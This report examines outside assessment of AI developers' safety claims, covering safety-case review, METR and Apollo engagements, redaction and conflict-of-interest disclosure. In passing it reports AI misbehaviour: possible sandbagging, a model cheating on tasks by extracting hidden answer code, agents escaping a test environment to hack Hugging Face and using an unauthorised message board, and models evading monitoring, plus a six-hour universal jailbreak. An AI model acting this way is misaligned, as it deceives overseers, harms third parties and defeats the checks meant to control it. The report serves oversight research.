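Assurance 2.0 is a method that starts by breaking a safety case down into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Reviewers then check every step for defeaters, which are reasons the step might fail. A defeater could be a counterexample to a claim, a flaw in a test, or a gap between what the test measured and what the author concluded. The author has to resolve each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

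Two reviewers each took one branch of Google DeepMind's argument, listed its defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. The team also combined its strongest objections into three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment. Barrett and colleagues say they took this approach from Leveson, who advises trying to show that a system is unsafe. To avoid groupthink, they recommend that reviewers individually assess questions such as the possible routes to harm before discussing them or reading the developer's answers.

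The reviewers found that some of Google DeepMind's claims were too vague to check. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

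The reviewers also disputed Google DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because normal oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing so. Two software accidents, however, caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

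These examples show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but not that a saboteur could make several deliberate changes unnoticed. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example is much stronger, and it is enough to require an answer from Google DeepMind.

Barrett and colleagues weighed the company's test results by making the same comparison as a likelihood ratio, but they gave their answers in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth on the tested tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same judgements about situational awareness. One of their objections was that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately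 doing badly on a test).

The lack of contact with the developer made the review harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms may concern a use the company never intended. The company may also have unpublished hazard analyses that they found missing from the case. They say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before spending more time on it.

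The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit for a public safety justification and concluded that Assurance 2.0 had helped them find important problems. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-created the method, so that conclusion is partly a designer's assessment of his own tool. A better test would compare their results with those of a similar team that did not use the method.

The safety case was public, so the reviewers did not need confidential access to it. But they worried that criticism might discourage developers from publishing future safety cases, and took care to make theirs constructive. Even reviewers who have no contract with the developer may therefore have a reason to soften their criticism.

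### Rivals as reviewers

Few outsiders know as much about testing AI models as a competing developer does. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models for signs of misalignment. Each used its in-house tests, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

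Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. o3 and o4-mini refused much less often and gave more false answers.

A rival has a commercial reason to find fault, so Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is stronger evidence than the same verdict from OpenAI would be. That motive is also a reason to discount a rival's criticisms somewhat, although other researchers could check them because the models were already public.

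However, the companies were reviewing each other, which may have made both more lenient. A company that publishes a harsh review can expect one in return, and both benefit if legislators believe that developers can check each other. One exercise can't show whether competition or mutual leniency had more influence.

Rival developers are better suited to testing released models than to reviewing confidential risk reports. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used to train Opus 4, which Anthropic almost certainly would not have shown to OpenAI. When the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, neither reviewed the other's argument for releasing a model. But each could run tests that the other had not thought of, which someone who only reads a report cannot do.

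### What developers want from reviewers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' account of what outside assessment is for. To confirm the developer's work, assessors can repeat tests, examine how the developer designed them, or check the reasoning from results to conclusion. They can also use different methods to see whether the conclusion still holds, or provide the developer with expertise and extra staff.

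METR's reviews and the review of Google DeepMind's case mainly followed the developer's reasoning. The Forum lists flaws that such reviews can catch, including selective use of favourable data, circular arguments, and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Checking the design of a test can reveal that it measures the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. Repeating the test can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran it, which reviewers can't find by reading about the design.

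The Forum believes outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety process but can't replace it. Developers decide when to involve assessors and how deeply, and they share only the minimum information assessors need. This protects secrets, but it also lets the developer influence which problems an assessor can find. This arrangement gives assessors no power over a release. Because the Forum represents the companies being assessed, its account reflects what they will accept more than what the public needs.

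### Tests never run and evidence never shown

The Forum acknowledges that safeguards may work differently in practice from how documents describe them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed filters against requests about biological weapons among the company's precautions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off at the time on contractors' platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, and they stayed off for eleven months in total. METR did not review that part of the report. To discover the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the filters covered every route into the models, or inspect the traffic.

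A careful reviewer can sometimes notice that a developer never ran an important test. METR, for example, recommended training a model to hide misaligned reasoning, to see how well it could. But METR could not know what the experiment would have shown, and the developer was free to ignore the recommendation. A developer could also run such a test, dislike the result and leave it out. If nothing in the report depended on the missing result, the reviewer might have no reason to suspect it existed.

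As a partial remedy, METR used a checklist in the pilot to ask Anthropic to confirm that the company had not withheld any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. A developer can usually hide a bad result without saying anything false, but once asked such a question it has to lie, refuse to answer or disclose the result. Like Milgrom's "I have reported everything I know", such a statement needs verifying, and METR could verify little of what Anthropic told it. METR could not publish the company's answers and had interviewed only one employee to check them.

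Reviews also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic had raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The March review is therefore not grounds for reassurance about the later models.

METR has also begun to write risk assessments itself. The first, a pilot called *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers AI agents inside four developers. An assessor who writes the report can choose which questions to ask, but still needs the developers to provide the evidence.

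## What outside assessors may see and publish

Developers usually ask assessors to sign a contract before sharing any of that evidence, and the contract's terms can make an assessor dependent on the developer even when it works for free. METR took no fee for testing OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. METR disclosed this in the first lines of the summary. It added in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

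### Questions, evidence, staff and time

A developer can influence a report by deciding what the assessor will investigate. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, matches Fortune in describing the period OpenAI defined as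 7 to 13 July. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for the days after the attack.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, an assessor can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access adds all of them, along with the ability to train the model further. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes assessors less likely to miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one.

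METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why an assessor needs records as well as scores. METR tried to measure the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An assessor who had received only a table of passes and failures could not have known that the result depended on how cheating was counted.

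METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported some of the model's misbehaviour. But it warned that a future model might appear better behaved only because it had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR thought no ordinary pre-release test could rule this out, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Employees who can speak freely can tell an assessor which documents to ask for and which explanations to doubt. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to interview staff. It also wants them to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour.

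Assessors also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Mother Jones, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on OpenAI's premises, and two further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

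An assessor can also decline to give a verdict. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, says that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. That is more useful to readers than a hurried report of "no problems found", which they might mistake for reassurance.

### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

The model an assessor tests may not be the one the developer releases. In spring 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from getting help with cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak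 they had verified. AISI could not properly check the final version.

AISI's published finding applies to safeguards that OpenAI then changed. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault, but the evidence for the new safeguards comes from OpenAI and testers it recruited. The original search took six hours, so repeating it on the final version need not have delayed the launch for long, though another six hours without a jailbreak would not have proved that none existed.

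AISI had no power to insist on a retest. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart as voluntary. A contract could solve this problem by requiring the developer to submit the final version for a retest whenever an assessor finds a serious fault, and by letting the assessor say publicly if no retest took place.

### Who approves the published version

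In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI answered that evaluators could freely publish findings from testing a released model, but anything from the testing period before release was either confidential or needed permission to publish. According to the same responses, OpenAI also had the final say on what its system cards included from evaluators' reports. Assessors were therefore free to publish mainly where the developer's permission mattered least, since anyone can test a model that is already on sale.

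METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol summary only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. There is no reason to doubt this, but an informal understanding depends on goodwill, which would be most strained if METR wanted to publish something alarming a few days before a launch.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It wrote a private report for each of the four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

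However, until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the exercise without any public announcement. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, if 20 would do badly and half of those left while all the others stayed, readers would see results for 90 companies, of which 10, or 11%, had done badly, instead of the true 20%. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start.

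METR acknowledges that its decisions were affected by its need for good relationships with the companies. It challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good practice, but readers can't tell whether METR was equally strict with flattering ones.

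METR and Redwood accepted tighter restrictions when they each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses. According to the Singapore news outlet CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently reveal that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in regular use, but the assessors had not checked the fixes.

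A detailed public list of weaknesses could help someone exploit them, so the broad summary was reasonable. Forbidding the assessors to mention redactions is harder to justify, because saying that OpenAI had removed technical details would not help anyone attack the system.

| Engagement | What the assessors could examine | The developer's control over publication | What readers could learn about redactions |
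|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post and could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR disclosed the approval process and said it changed no conclusions |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | The most capable internal models of four developers, and private information on how the companies used and monitored AI | Companies could redact their own non-public information or leave silently, but could not approve the report | METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
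| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Evidence of the agents' behaviour, over six days on OpenAI's premises | OpenAI defined the period in scope and could redact | The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI (reported October 2026) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Assessors could publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | The assessors could not independently disclose redactions |

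More access did not bring more freedom to publish. The researchers in the monitoring pilot saw OpenAI's internal code but could say less about redactions than METR could after testing GPT-5.6 Sol from outside. Readers therefore can't tell from a developer's claim of "deep access" how much the assessors were free to publish.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the Hugging Face report posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that it could not be called independent in any sense. OpenAI could redact the report, refuse future access or stop providing free computing. The objection is right about OpenAI's power but goes too far if it means that readers should ignore the findings. The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, a finding unfavourable to OpenAI. The company's power is a better reason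 to doubt the report's reassuring findings or to suspect that it left something out.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually for weeks or months, and can follow up what it finds. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, also linked to the White House accord. The assessors would have some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. According to the terms quoted on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, their tasks differ considerably:

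- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
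- Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't share results about internal-only models with the public. Both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

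Apollo has published unusually specific rules for its reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

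The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, since the employee might be wrong, and an attestation puts OpenAI on record if the statement later proves false. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, which makes guessing easier. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

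Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

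OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The work is worth doing even under these terms, since METR may find failures in the training run that OpenAI's own monitors missed. But the agreements give assessors much less access than employees have. Employees can usually ask a colleague a question without getting approval, and they come across problems in their work that nobody assigned them to look for. An assessor with a narrow task and a list of approved contacts will find fewer such problems.

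### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the start of October 2026, six weeks before it announced these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

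Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in which the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

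OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It wrote that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. OpenAI said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and never dismisses anyone for doing so. It added that it generally keeps employment matters private.

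Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts, because neither side has published evidence of what the researchers shared or why OpenAI objected. Both also have reputations to protect. OpenAI must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, or it would hesitate to let assessors in at all. But if employees don't know what they may share, it is safest for them to tell assessors less. Written rules on what employees may share with an assessor, and a promise not to punish anyone who follows them, would protect the company's secrets and its staff.

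### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic had also pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, starting with Accenture's. When it announced that partnership, the company said employee-like access would let such evaluators check whether it was keeping its safety commitments (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). By mid-October, only METR had roughly that much access.

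In difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open to the evaluators' requests. METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

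On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

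Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. In October, Anthropic's other partnerships, including one with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, were at an early stage, and it was in talks with Hugging Face.

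These terms are clearly better than those OpenAI has announced. Anthropic compares them to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous because Anthropic, unlike a bank, chooses its evaluators. A first-tier assessor that hopes for promotion to the second tier also has a reason to please Anthropic, which decides who is promoted.

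### When the secret is the evidence

METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, published on 5 November, shows how redaction can limit a report even when the assessor is free to reach its own conclusions. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic described the study as separate from the embedded evaluations. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined private data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

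Anthropic's reason had some merit. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. A reader who wants AI development to slow down might agree with him about the roadmap but still regret that Anthropic decided what the public could see.

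Much of the removed evidence could support several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore need to know how METR weighed the evidence as well as what it concluded. METR said that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. An expert who disagrees with the estimate can't repeat the analysis or say which step is wrong.

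Secrecy can also be a legitimate way to protect a developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues explain that an assessor with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Assessors who work for several companies can also unintentionally carry knowledge between them. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

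Many precautions against leaks don't affect what an assessor concludes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes letting its researchers see records only from models they have permission to view, and restricting which programs can run on its computers. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, escorts and rooms where assessors can read documents without taking copies. In the monitoring pilot, the researchers used devices that never left OpenAI's premises. These measures protect the files, so a developer that also wants to approve the conclusions needs a separate justification.

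One way to tell whether a developer is protecting a secret or controlling a finding is to ask whether it would remove the same fact from a favourable report. If a developer removes an assessor's finding that a monitor checks 60% of the agents' actions, it is protecting a secret if it would also have removed a figure of 99%, because either would help an attacker, but hiding a weakness if it would have left 99% in. Readers can't observe what the developer would have done, but the contract can define the confidential categories before anyone knows the results, and the assessor can object publicly when a redaction doesn't fit them.

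### Stating what was withheld

A report can describe what it leaves out without revealing confidential information. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked about redactions. Lucas Sato replied with a short list that gave away nothing useful to a competitor: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

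METR now puts a redaction summary at the top of some reports. For the study of Anthropic's pace, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that information. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, according to the German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had to keep secret.

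These summaries still depend on the assessor's opinion of what matters. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that, except where noted, no important information was missing, although the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. A count of redactions by company and category would have shown readers how much had been removed, without requiring METR to decide what was important.

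An assessor could give two verdicts, one based on everything it saw and one based only on public evidence. Suppose it first puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%. The published evidence lowers this to 6%, and the confidential evidence lowers it further, to 1%. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of the reduction depends on trusting the assessor. With both figures, the reader can see that the published evidence supports 6%, and that the drop from 6% to 1% depends on the assessor's reading of documents nobody else can check.

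If the contract allowed it, the developer could let another assessor or a public body such as AISI read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the redactions fitted the agreed categories and whether the evidence supported the conclusion. A few more people would see the redacted material, but no competitor would have to.

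## What disclosing a conflict of interest achieves

In a conflict-of-interest disclosure, authors report any stake they have in deployment, such as shares in the developer or a fee from it. Readers who know about a stake should be able to discount what the author wrote, and authors who expect readers to find out may write more carefully or give up the stake.

Discounting a report corrects the reader's estimate without improving the report. In the earlier worked example, disclosure could raise a trusting reader's estimate of the danger from 2.4% to the correct 6.6%, but the author who suppressed half of all alarms would still pass 60 of every 100 unsafe models.

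### The coin jars

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can leave readers worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and showed them six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew this range. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

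Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale for their estimator's accuracy. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further their estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. Some of these advisers' suggestions included a disclosure of this in large bold type. All advisers could also earn a bonus for an accurate private estimate, so the researchers could compare each adviser's advice with their actual belief about the value.

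| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and answer | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

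Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated their private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was not disclosed and by $7.10 when the estimator knew about it. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between the suggestion and the estimator's answer grew by only about $2.50, which was not a statistically significant increase. Estimators made larger errors and earned less with disclosure, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

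Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may have expected people to discount their advice and raised their suggestions to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

Most people in the experiment undervalued the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and discounting it could make an answer worse. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near their university. People judged these prices better than the jars, each adviser and estimator stayed paired for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Estimators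 now discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as in the first experiment.

Readers may find it hard to ignore a claim even when they distrust it. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The warnings made no significant difference. A reader who sees "very low risk" at the top of a summary may have the same difficulty, even if the footnotes disclose the author's shares.

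An AI developer's employees could respond to disclosure as the advisers did. Suppose the author who suppressed half of all alarms begins to suppress three-quarters, reasoning that readers now know about her shares. She would pass 80 of every 100 unsafe models instead of 60. A model she called safe would then have an 8.4% chance of being unsafe, but a reader who correctly discounted for her old behaviour would still put the chance at 6.6%.

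### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The advisers in both experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Its advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled. Advisees saw only nine dots and earned $5 if their estimate was within ten of the right number.

In the first experiment, every adviser earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100 dots. Disclosure backfired again, raising the average overestimate in the advice from 29 dots to 92.

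In the second experiment, advisers could choose between $10 for an estimate at least 100 dots too high and $5 for an accurate one. When they didn't have to disclose their choice, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, 33% chose that option, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who answered correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave an ethical reason for refusing.

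A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. With no disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and about 24% when it was voluntary. In the voluntary group, every adviser who refused the conflict disclosed the refusal. Advisees learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made silence suspicious. Silence is much less revealing when readers don't know that the author had something to disclose, as the apple sellers showed.

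Disclosure protected advisees by leading more advisers to give up their conflict of interest. It did not make the advisers who kept the conflict more honest. In the third experiment, they exaggerated by 144 dots without disclosure and by 146 when disclosure was compulsory.

For AI, this suggests that disclosure should help most where the stake is optional. An outside assessor can sell its shares in a developer, and a developer can choose not to pay safety staff a bonus for launching on time. Both have a reason to do so if they would otherwise have to publish the amount. An employee can't give up a salary without leaving the job, so disclosing it will probably only affect how much readers discount what the employee writes.

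Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much other pressures help. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) examined whether the threat of punishment could offset the harm from disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) gave advisers reputations and found that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That competition would not protect the public in AI, because developers usually choose the assessor.

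Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find benefits from disclosure but doubt that these carry over to real life. They think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the objection applies well to AI because a developer's staff mostly believe what they write. A reader who looks only for deliberate lies will therefore discount their claims too little.

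### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-known case of late disclosure in AI evaluation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, released it in November 2024 with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch's paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper the same day.

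In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the project, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

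Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing, whose solutions Epoch would withhold. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics, so readers of the December announcement needed to know who had access to them. The secrecy also prevented the mathematicians from choosing whether to write problems for OpenAI, and some might have declined.

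Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. The result was therefore not evidence of cheating, but it did show how much a score can depend on such details. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding and access to data, and it now publishes, alongside the benchmark, what OpenAI owns and can see.

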